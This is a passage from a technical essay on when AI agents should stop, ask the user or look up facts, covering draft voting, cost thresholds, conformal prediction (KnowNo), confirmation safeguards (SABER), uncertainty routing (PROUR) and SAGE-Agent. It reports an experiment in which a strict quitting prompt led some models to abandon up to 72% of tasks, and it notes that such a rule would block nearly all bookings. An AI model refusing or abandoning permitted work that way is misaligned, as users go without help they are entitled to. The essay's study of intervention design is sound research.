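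Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of its own eight answers, then compared that choice with the most common answer among the eight. Taking the most common answer was more accurate by 8 and 11 points for the smallest model and by 5 and 17 points for the middle one. For the largest, the difference was 1 to 2 points and could have been due to chance. The smallest model hardly judged the answers, since it picked the first one on the list about three-quarters of the time.

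Counting votes works better for maths answers than for actions. For web actions and a much larger model, extra judging was the better use of tokens. On WebArena-Lite, five drafts with ten calls to the judge succeeded 44.6% of the time, while a vote over ten drafts succeeded 43.2% of the time and used slightly more tokens. The difference in success could be due to chance. On Online-Mind2Web, calling the judge once per step raised success by 7 percentage points compared with voting and used 8% more tokens.

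*RTLC* (2026) reports a similar advantage on JudgeBench, which tests how well models evaluate other models' answers. A critic that read ten candidate verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict on 24 items and was right on 18.

But these judges read several drafts, so their results show that adding a critique to sampling helps, not that a critique can replace sampling. An agent can also sample several critiques of one plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), voting over five critiques of each plan raised accuracy on planning problems to 84.6%, from 79.7% with a single critique.

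No published experiment appears to give several drafts and a critique of one draft the same computation and compare how well each detects mistakes before the agent acts. *RubricRefine* (2026) covers agents that revise their tool calls before executing them, and reports success against both the number of model calls and the number of tokens. Those two measures of computation would suit such a comparison. But success after revision measures how well a method repairs mistakes, and an operator deciding when to pause the agent needs to know how well it detects them.

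A fair test could use the design of *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), where the software freezes each set of proposed tool calls and sends a random half of these sets to a reviewer. The reviewer approves or replaces the calls before anything runs. Because the selection is random, a difference in outcomes can't come from reviewing only the harder steps. To compare the two methods, the software could send some calls to a critic, use the same number of tokens on extra drafts for others, and record which warnings came before real mistakes.

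## How much disagreement should stop the agent?

An agent should stop when acting is likely to do more harm than stopping, so how much disagreement justifies a pause depends on what the action could damage. A single sampled plan that differs from the others may be enough reason to hold back a payment. With a web search, the agent may not need to ask the user even if it samples five plans and all of them differ.

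### Weighing an error against a question

Let p be the probability that the drafted action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping always prevents the error, acting has an expected loss of p × H, while stopping costs C whether or not the action was right. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

The units can be money, minutes or anything else, as long as H and C use the same ones. Suppose a question takes up 2 units of the traveller's time and patience. If a wrong booking change does 200 units of harm, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1%. If the agent is only adding a flight to a shortlist and a mistake does 5 units of harm, it should ask only when the risk is above 40%.

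No single threshold suits both actions. At a threshold of 10%, the software would make a booking change with a 5% risk, accepting an expected loss of 10 units to avoid the 2-unit loss from asking a question. It would also ask about a shortlist entry with a 20% risk, losing 2 units to avoid an expected loss of 1.

Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. They also describe a later refinement, learning to defer, which accounts for mistakes by whoever takes over. If the traveller picks the wrong flight in 1% of replies, the expected loss from asking about the booking change rises from 2 units to 4, and the threshold doubles to 2%.

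### Turning an agreement share into an error rate

The rule needs a probability of error, and an agreement share isn't one. To convert it, an operator can take past decisions of the same kind, group them by how the drafts split, and count how many actions in each group were wrong. Here are some invented figures for booking changes:

| Split of five drafts | Past decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
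| All five match | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Four match | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Three or fewer match | 50 | 15 | 30% |

With these error rates and a penalty of 2 units for asking a question, disagreement affects the decision only when the penalty for a mistake is between about 7 and 50 units. At 25 units, for example, the threshold is 8%, and the agent should ask whenever any draft differs from the rest. At 200 units, the threshold is 1%, so the agent should ask even when all five drafts match. At 5 units, the agent should never ask, however much the drafts disagree.

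At real error rates, comparing drafts can be just as little help in deciding whether to take the most harmful actions. In Mehta's experiment, about 12% of answers were wrong even when three GPT-5 runs agreed. If booking changes had a similar error rate, full agreement would be far from enough to justify making an unconfirmed change that could cause a loss of 200 units.

The error rates apply only to the model, prompt, temperature, number of drafts and equivalence rule that produced them. By the same calculation as for matching drafts, an operator needs 299 unanimous cases with no errors to show that the error rate is below 1%. A new kind of action has no past cases, so a cautious operator would start by asking every time, then use the replies to set a threshold.

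### How KnowNo sets its threshold

A robot planner from 2023 shows how to set a threshold from past cases and obtain a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, called the method KnowNo. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

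1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids penalising actions that simply take more words to describe.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
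4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else 0.05, a threshold of 0.12 leaves both bowls as options, so the robot asks. It would act if the threshold were 0.40, because only the plastic bowl would remain.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, example situations in which a person has marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400. Suppose the user wants the right option to survive step 3 at least 85% of the time. The software ranks the model's 400 scores for the right options from highest to lowest and uses the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up) as the threshold. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 400, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it reaches the threshold is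 therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. In this simple form, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter calculation that holds, with 99% confidence, for the set they collected. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose wrongly only when the right option has been excluded, which happens in at most 15% of situations.

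The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but more options then stay above the threshold and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The right option still stayed above the threshold often enough to meet the guarantee, but the robot needed help in 86% of situations instead of 67%.

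The method requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. A travel-booking agent calibrated on holidaymakers would lose its guarantee if it started serving business travellers or an airline changed its fare rules. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, so an agent could meet an 85% target while choosing correctly in nearly all the easy cases but only half of the hard ones.

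Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food and tidied an office kitchen. In the table, "cumulative" is a simpler rule that adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a set level.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Situations with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
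| Food sorting, cumulative | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, cumulative | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing correct plans and asked fewer questions than the cumulative rule did, but it still asked for help in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot sometimes chose a correct plan but failed to carry it out, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

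The 85% guarantee also weights every wrong choice equally, so heating a metal bowl counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a plate. To follow the cost rule, an operator would have to calibrate harmful and harmless actions separately, with a much stricter target for the harmful ones.

### Could KnowNo use votes instead of probabilities?

KnowNo scores options by the model's probabilities. Ren and colleagues also tested a voting method that asked the model the multiple-choice question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and scored each option by how often the model chose it. In simulation, this method did well when the user accepted a fairly high error rate. But in some situations the model never chose the right option in 20 attempts, so asking for more help eventually stopped raising the success rate. The voting method also took 20 times as much computation.

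The voting method had no conformal threshold, but Ren and colleagues suggest adding one. Conformal prediction works with any score, including the share of five drafts that chose an action, but a small number of drafts limits its usefulness. Suppose the target is 85% and the right action is missing from all five drafts in 20% of the calibration cases. The right action scores zero in those cases, and meeting the target means covering some of them, so the threshold has to be zero. Every possible action then passes, including those that appear in no draft, and the agent has to ask every time.

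Later work has concentrated on tasks with many steps. KnowNo covers these by calibrating on whole runs. It gives each run the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so a threshold low enough for the run is low enough for each of its steps. Lin and colleagues point out that error rates can add up when they are guaranteed only for single steps. With a 1% limit on each of 30 steps, the error rate for the run is guaranteed only to be at most 30%. Lin and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Kotte that sets the thresholds for several stages of a system together, so that one guarantee covers them all.

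### How false alarms accumulate

A false alarm is a stop at a step where the drafted action was right. If 5% of such steps cause a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 30-step run with no wrong actions has a 0.95^30, or 21%, chance of finishing without one. The software would therefore interrupt 79% of these runs, with an average of 1.5 false alarms per run. Interrupting only 10% of them would require a false alarm rate of about 0.35% per step.

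Steps in a real run aren't independent. If an ambiguous request makes the drafts disagree at every step, the false alarms are concentrated in a few runs and the other runs have none. The average is still 1.5 false alarms per run, but the share of runs with at least one can be as low as 5%.

Lin and colleagues discuss anytime-valid tests, which are statistical tests that keep the false-alarm rate for a whole run below a chosen limit no matter how often the software checks. Nobody has yet adapted them to agents, whose own actions produce the evidence being tested.

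Checking fewer steps is a simpler remedy. If the software compares drafts at only five of the 30 steps, false alarms at a rate of 5% per check interrupt 23% of runs instead of 79%.

### Checking only the actions that change something

The obvious steps to check are those that change state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that these make up only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps in τ-Bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service, or about five steps in a run of 30.

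Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a successful run of the same task and counted the extra or missing state-changing actions. Each one cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain. Each extra or missing read-only action cut them by 1% to 19%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, these figures imply that one extra or missing state-changing action would lower a 70% chance of success to below 10%, while one extra or missing read-only action would lower it only to about 65%.

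The contrast arises partly because τ-Bench scores a run largely by whether the database ends up in the right state, and a look-up can't alter the database. Still, real travellers also care more about their bookings than about how many searches the agent made. The analysis also only counts actions, so it would miss a change to the wrong flight if the number of changes was right.

SABER is a safeguard based on this finding. Before a state-changing action, a second model restates the relevant rules for the agent. It then describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. Read-only actions skip both steps. SABER also trims the conversation history so that confirmations don't crowd out other information. It takes no extra samples, and its confirmation request doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty.

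Cuadron and colleagues tested it on a version of τ-Bench in which they had corrected the faulty tasks. Another language model simulated the user. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
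| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The airline set has only 50 tasks, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance. The gains for Qwen3 are much larger, and a further test with that model tried the two safeguards separately and together. On airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone to 68.7%, and both together to 78.7%. On shop tasks, each safeguard alone reached about 81%, while the combination reached 77.7%. Reminders were about as effective as confirmation, and they don't interrupt anybody, so an operator could reasonably add them first and then see how many errors remain for other checks to catch.

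Comparing drafts could reduce the number of confirmations. SABER would interrupt a typical 30-step run about five times. Software that asked only when drafts of those five actions disagreed would interrupt far less often, but would also carry out mistakes that all the drafts shared and the user might have caught. For the 200-unit booking change in the invented figures above, asking every time is still better, because even unanimous drafts are wrong 4% of the time.

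### Would stopping improve the outcome?

So far, the cost rule has assumed that stopping prevents the error, but sometimes it can't. Suppose two travellers ask for a later flight, and the agent has a 60% chance of failing in both cases. The first traveller didn't say which day they want to fly, so one question would probably solve the problem. The second gave every detail, but the later flights are almost full and the agent may not find a seat. Asking the second traveller a question would be just as disruptive, but it wouldn't help.

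Lin and colleagues use the term intervention advantage for what matters here:

intervention advantage = expected utility if the system intervenes − expected utility if the agent continues

Utility is a single number for how good the outcome is, usually with costs subtracted. An intervention is worthwhile if its advantage is positive. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the definition in *Calibration Is Not Control* and measured how much an agent loses by relying on the risk of failure alone.

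One study used a household game that software can replay exactly. It tested the system's three choices from the same point in a run: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Among the points where a learned score put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

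Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the values of the scores without changing which cases rank as riskier. In one test, recalibration cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average utility lost compared with the best choice in hindsight stayed at 0.318. When Zhang and colleagues trained the score to predict the utility of handing over rather than the chance of failure, with everything else unchanged, this loss fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

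The expert in those tests had access to the solution, so they then used a real model, GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks.

| When the system hands over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 40% |
| When failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| When handing over is likely to pay off | 35% | 45% |

The system that considered the benefit of intervening handed over less often and completed more tasks. But it could also quit, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. The advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks, and on HotpotQA it could have been due to chance. The method also needs an environment where software can go back and try each choice, which an airline's live booking system doesn't allow.

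### When stopping does damage

An intervention can also turn a right action into a wrong one. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that predicted failure very well (AUROC 0.94). When the critic estimated a failure risk above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the prompt.

On HotpotQA, every version of this intervention cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to below 40%, but lowered GLM-4.7's by only zero to four points. In a household game, adding warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

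Sethi's formula for critiques, described earlier, explains this pattern. If r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils, intervening raises the success rate only when the failure rate is above d / (r + d). In a pilot test on the household game, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the intervention helped slightly. On a task where the agent usually succeeds, the same intervention would spoil far more runs than it rescued.

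They recommend running such a pilot on about 50 tasks before switching on any intervention. That is enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but it gives only a rough estimate of d when the agent rarely succeeds, because there are few successful runs that the intervention could spoil.

The basic cost rule can include both effects. Let r now be the chance that stopping corrects a wrong action, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Stopping is worthwhile when

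p × r × H − (1 − p) × d × H > C

If a question about the 200-unit booking change corrects 90% of wrong actions but spoils 2% of right ones, perhaps because the traveller misreads it, the threshold rises from 1% to 3.3%. Most of the increase comes from the spoiled actions, because right actions are much more common than wrong ones. Writing a short question that shows the options clearly is therefore worth some effort. Asking the model to try again is riskier, because it may abandon an action that was right.

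### Telling the agent to quit

A much simpler approach is to tell the agent in its prompt that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each of the 144 test cases leaves out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give a delivery person called Alice Smith access to the house, but it isn't clear which contact the user means.

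One version of the prompt gave the agent the option to quit. A stricter version required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the stricter prompt with one that didn't mention quitting.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
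| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

On average across all 12 models, the stricter prompt raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome.

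The small average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six proprietary models, which did most of the quitting. It rose slightly for the other six, most of which hardly ever quit. Most of the models also started at around 1 out of 3, so their helpfulness had little room to fall.

More importantly, every test case was risky by design, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would quit safe tasks. Taken literally, the strict prompt sets the risk threshold close to zero for every action, and an agent can almost never rule out all negative consequences. That threshold may suit a bank transfer, but an AI agent that books travel would struggle to book anything under it. An operator could limit the instruction to state-changing actions, or specify in the prompt which mistakes are serious.

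The agents in this experiment decided whether to quit based on a single draft, so the prompt can't reveal cases where the model is sure of one action but would have chosen another on a second attempt.

### Choosing between asking, searching and acting

An agent usually has more choices than to act or stop. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller called SURE-Act that chooses between four kinds of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. It scores each kind with an extended version of the cost rule:

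score = chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error here is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η determine how much the two penalties count. The controller picks the kind of action with the highest score, and the agent's own model then writes the question or tool call.

To train the controller, Liu and colleagues paused a simulated assistant at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted kind of action in a separate copy of the environment. When they repeated the process at a temperature of zero, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. One trial per action therefore didn't reliably identify the best choice in a simulator, and an operator will find it even harder to estimate the advantage of stopping from a few real cases.

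The most useful result is that decision rules that intervened more often tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.77 across nine rules). When the controller chose the action throughout the run, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.03 compared with the agent alone.

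The controller's gain is uncertain. On new types of task, it ranked actions no better than chance. Liu and colleagues compared it with a simple schedule that forced one fixed kind of action about as often as the controller intervened. The controller raised the score by 0.028 and the schedule by 0.008, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence for limiting interventions is therefore better than the evidence for using this controller to choose them.

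In the same experiment, a rule based on votes among samples scored the same as a rule that always searched, so the votes apparently added no useful information. Stated confidence, adjusted for costs, did slightly better. However, the experiment tested choices between broad kinds of action, and votes on those can't show that samples disagree about which of two flights to choose.

The controller improved the score, but critical errors rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in every test of the final version for which Liu and colleagues report them. One possible reason is that they set both penalty weights to 1, so an unauthorised irreversible action counted for no more than a failed task. Halving or doubling the weight on critical errors had little effect on the choice of actions. If an irreversible action is 100 times as harmful as a failed task, the weight under the cost rule is 100, far outside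 the range they tried.

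## Once stopped, should the agent ask the user or look for the facts?

The agent should ask the user when its sampled plans differ because the request is unclear, and use its tools to look for the answer when they differ because it lacks a fact. A disagreement score alone doesn't show which is the problem. Some newer methods try to find out by sampling several interpretations of the request, or by listing the details the agent can't fill in.

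### One score, several causes

Suppose three of five drafts choose F212 and two choose F218. The vote entropy is 0.97 bits, whatever caused the split. If the traveller wrote "move my flight to a later one", the drafts may differ because "later" could mean the next departure or the evening, which only the traveller can settle. If the traveller wrote "put me on the next flight with a free seat", the request is clear, but the agent may not know whether F212 is full. It can find out with one search, and asking the traveller wouldn't help.

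Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction and add causes that fit neither description. If the airline's system lists F212 as full and a minute later as free, the agent should repeat the query or try another source. If it searched for the wrong date three steps ago, it should go back and plan again.

Drafts can also differ only because the software draws tokens at random. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats this randomness as a third source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge. It also cites Kirchhof and colleagues, who argue that the usual two-way split loses its meaning in open-ended conversations. Still, even a rough split can help a stopped agent choose between asking the user and looking for the facts.

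### How PROUR splits the disagreement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, present a method called PROUR, short for "proactive uncertainty routing". At each step it chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the facts:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes one plausible interpretation of what the user wants. The software repeats this five times, and no attempt sees the others.
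2. For each interpretation, the model drafts four next actions. The software discards invalid drafts and merges duplicates into a single list.
3. For each interpretation, the software computes how likely the model is to write each action on the list, and scales these probabilities to add up to 1.
4. The software averages the five sets of probabilities, computes the entropy of the average, and splits it into two parts.

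The split is

total entropy = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within each interpretation

This is the ensemble formula again, but the members are different interpretations of the request and nothing else varies, so the disagreement term measures ambiguity instead of missing knowledge. Li and colleagues credit this idea to Hou and colleagues, who in 2024 had a model answer several clarified versions of the same question.

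Two interpretations of the flight request are enough to show how the split works. The percentages are the probabilities of choosing F212 and F218.

| First interpretation | Second interpretation | Total (bits) | Between | Within | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ask the user |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | Check the facts |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | Ask the user |

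In the first row, the interpretations might be "the next departure" and "an evening flight". Each leads to a single flight, so the agent needs to know which interpretation the traveller meant. In the second row, they might be "the next flight with a free seat" and "the earliest way home". Both lead to F212 if it has a seat and to F218 if it doesn't, so asking the traveller to choose between them would change nothing.

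PROUR asks the user if the disagreement between interpretations is above 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the facts if the entropy within interpretations is above 0.20, and acts if it isn't. In the third row, both values are above their thresholds, so the order of the tests matters. Li and colleagues test for ambiguity first because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user meant. For example, if the traveller wants an evening flight, it doesn't matter whether F212 has a free seat.

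When PROUR checks the facts, a second component writes a question such as "Does F212 have free seats?" A language model with read-only tools answers it. This verifier must cite a tool result, a calculation or a rule, or reply that the evidence is insufficient. It can't change a booking, so a needless check wastes time but does no damage.

PROUR has no fourth option to hand the task to someone else, which an agent may need when neither the user nor the tools can supply the answer. It also depends on the model generating the right interpretation. If all five interpretations assume the next departure, the ambiguity score is zero even if the user meant a later one.

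### Is it better to ask before searching?

Some ambiguities become visible only after a search. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that describe a film, company or other subject too vaguely to identify it. A language model played the user and gave a clue if the agent asked a good question. The figures are averages across nine models on the same set of ambiguous points.

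| What the agent did | Ambiguous points resolved |
|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Kept searching, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

The figure for asking is high partly because the clue is there to identify the right answer. The low figure for repeated searching is more informative. These agents had probably found several candidates, but more searching couldn't reveal which one the user had in mind. They may also have searched longest at the hardest points, so the extra searching didn't necessarily make their guesses worse.

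This comparison leaves out agents that asked before searching, so it doesn't show which order is better. PROUR's rule also delays more questions than it seems to, because it compares the next actions that interpretations lead to, not their meanings. Before the travel agent has looked at the timetable, "the next departure" and "an evening flight" both lead to a search for later flights, so the agent searches. If it finds only one later flight, both interpretations lead to that flight and the agent doesn't need to ask the traveller.

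Without a rule of this kind, models often don't ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification. In Tao and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, although about 90% of its questions led to the right answer. Telling the models that requests might be ambiguous made them much better at detecting ambiguity, but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

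### Does PROUR improve the results?

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench, the customer-service simulation used to test SABER. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, served as the agent, the user and the verifier, and also generated the interpretations. The table includes three simplified versions of PROUR, as well as Ask-before-Plan, the best of the five earlier methods they compared.

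| Method | Retail | Airline | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, questions to the user only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, fact checks only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, with a model choosing the route | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

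The full method raised average success by almost 11 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. It also took fewer steps, although the step count excludes the 30 model calls PROUR makes for each decision.

The evidence for the entropy split itself is weaker. The simple router in the fifth row prompts a model to choose whether to act, ask or check, without sampling or entropies. It reached 25.8%, and the 2.4-point gap could be due to chance with so few tasks. In a second test, on a newer version of the benchmark with telecom tasks added, PROUR averaged 29.0% and the simple router 26.3%. On that test's airline tasks, the simple router scored 36% and PROUR 30%.

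Fact checks alone did slightly better than the full method on airline tasks but worse than no intervention on retail tasks. An operator can't assume that either kind of intervention will help everywhere.

### How much comes from better questions?

Knowing whom to ask doesn't help much if the question is poor. PROUR's questions come from Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose. They rewarded it according to how much each answer helped:

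reward = log-probability of the target after the answer − log-probability of the target before it

The target for a question to the user is the user's true goal, which the experimenters know. The target for a fact check is the next action in a reference solution. The reward is an average over the target's tokens, so long targets don't count for more. A question gets a high reward if the traveller's reply makes "I want the evening flight" much more probable, and no reward if the probability doesn't change.

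During training, the simulated user gave information only in response to specific questions, and answered "Is there any additional information?" with "No, that's all." This kept the model from earning high rewards by asking the same vague question every time. The reward extends one from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), in which the question writer could ask only the user.

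Training accounts for about half of PROUR's gain. When the same small model wrote the questions without training, average success was 22.5%, roughly midway between the agent alone and the full method. But a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 28.8% without training, so an operator with access to a strong model may not need one trained specifically to write questions.

The other modules can also use stronger models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. An untrained Qwen3-8B question writer reached 46.9% with the same agent, so most of the gain didn't depend on training the question writer.

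The thresholds are harder to reuse. When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GLM-4-32B for both the agent and the interpretations, the best value for one threshold fell from 0.25 to 0.20 and the other from 0.20 to 0.08. Using the new thresholds raised success from 33.3% to 37.0%.

### Who had the missing information?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues measure how often PROUR chose the right route. GPT-5.5 first labelled 240 airline decisions as "act", "ask" or "check", and the researchers corrected its labels by hand. PROUR had a macro-F1 of 74.0%, compared with 54.2% for the simple router. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three responses. The F1 for a response is high only if the method finds most of the cases that need it and rarely chooses it wrongly.

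This 20-point advantage in routing led to only a 2.4-point advantage in completed tasks. One likely reason is that many routing mistakes, such as making an unnecessary check, don't prevent the agent from completing the task.

They also examined 19,022 points in earlier τ-Bench runs where the agent lacked some information or needed to verify it. In 89.1% of them, the information was available from tools, rules, calculations or the conversation so far. The other 10.9% depended on what the user wanted. The largest category, about a third of the total, was identifying the right customer, order or booking.

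An agent that asks the user about every doubt would therefore ask many questions that a tool could answer. The agents had asked such questions in 645 cases. But the 89.1% is a share of steps, including those the agent handled well, so it doesn't mean that missing facts cause 89% of failures. On their own, questions to the user raised average success more than fact checks did, perhaps because the agent already looks up many facts during its normal work.

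The percentages also make the boundary between user and world look clearer than it is. In the labels used to set the thresholds, a missing order number or email address counted as a fact about the world, even if the agent had to get it from the customer. PROUR would send such a case to the verifier, which can't ask the customer. The travel agent would do better to consider who can supply the missing detail. A booking reference is a fact about the world, but if the traveller hasn't logged in, only the traveller may know it.

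### How does SAGE-Agent choose a question?

SAGE-Agent looks for uncertainty in the arguments of a tool call instead of in a set of interpretations. *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a user who wants to call "Alex from work" and text Maya. The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex. There is only one Maya, but she has two numbers, so the agent does need to ask which to use. Someone who saw only the wording of the request would probably expect the agent to ask about Alex and not about Maya.

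The agent's model proposes several tool calls and marks any argument it can't determine as unknown. The software then assigns a probability of 1 to each known argument, 1/n to an unknown argument with n possible values, and a tiny number to an unknown argument with unlimited possible values. It multiplies these to get the probability of the whole call.

To choose a question, the software estimates how much the answer would raise the probability of the best call:

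value of a question = expected probability of the best call after the answer − its probability now

Suppose the travel agent must choose one of three later flights and pay by either card or voucher. That makes six possible calls, each with a probability of 1/6. Asking about the flight would leave two calls at 1/2 each, so the question is worth 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Asking about payment would leave three calls at 1/3 each, so that question is worth only 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. The agent therefore asks about the flight first.

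The software subtracts a penalty from a question's value for each time the agent has already asked about the same argument. The agent stops asking when one call is probable enough, when no remaining question is worth much, or when it reaches its question limit.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on simulated tasks in five areas, including travel booking. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent using GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative, an agent whose prompt included details of the possible arguments, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions per task. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in questions asked is too large for that.

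SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained all the necessary information. The formula also ignores how harmful a mistake would be. It assigns the same value to asking about a seat preference with three options as to asking about a flight with three options, and it does not penalize the first question about either. An operator could correct this by weighting each argument by the harm of getting it wrong.

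SAGE-Agent can ask only the user, so it can't use a tool to look up a missing fact. In Li and colleagues' comparison on τ-Bench, it averaged 21.1%, above the agent alone but below Ask-before-Plan. However, it can expose a gap that comparing drafts would miss, because the model can mark the flight as unknown even if every draft would choose F212. This works only if the model marks missing information as unknown, and Suri and colleagues note that models often invent missing arguments. Matsnev's simpler approach is to prompt the agent to rate how completely the user specified the request.

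### Confidence laundering

An agent that detects its uncertainty can still lose that information when one component passes a decision to the next. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a valid-looking output that later components rely on too heavily.

In the paper's example, one agent assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to three possible search queries, and another assigns 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both send the first query. The search tool receives the same text from each, so no later check of that text alone can distinguish the confident choice from the near tie. Similarly, if the travel agent passes a call for F212 to a separate booking component, the call looks the same whether it appeared in five drafts or three.

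An experiment tested how much of this uncertainty different kinds of message preserve. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer each HotpotQA question 20 times. A second component then had to predict whether the 20 answers varied widely.

| What the second component received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.62 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.79 |
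| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.87 |

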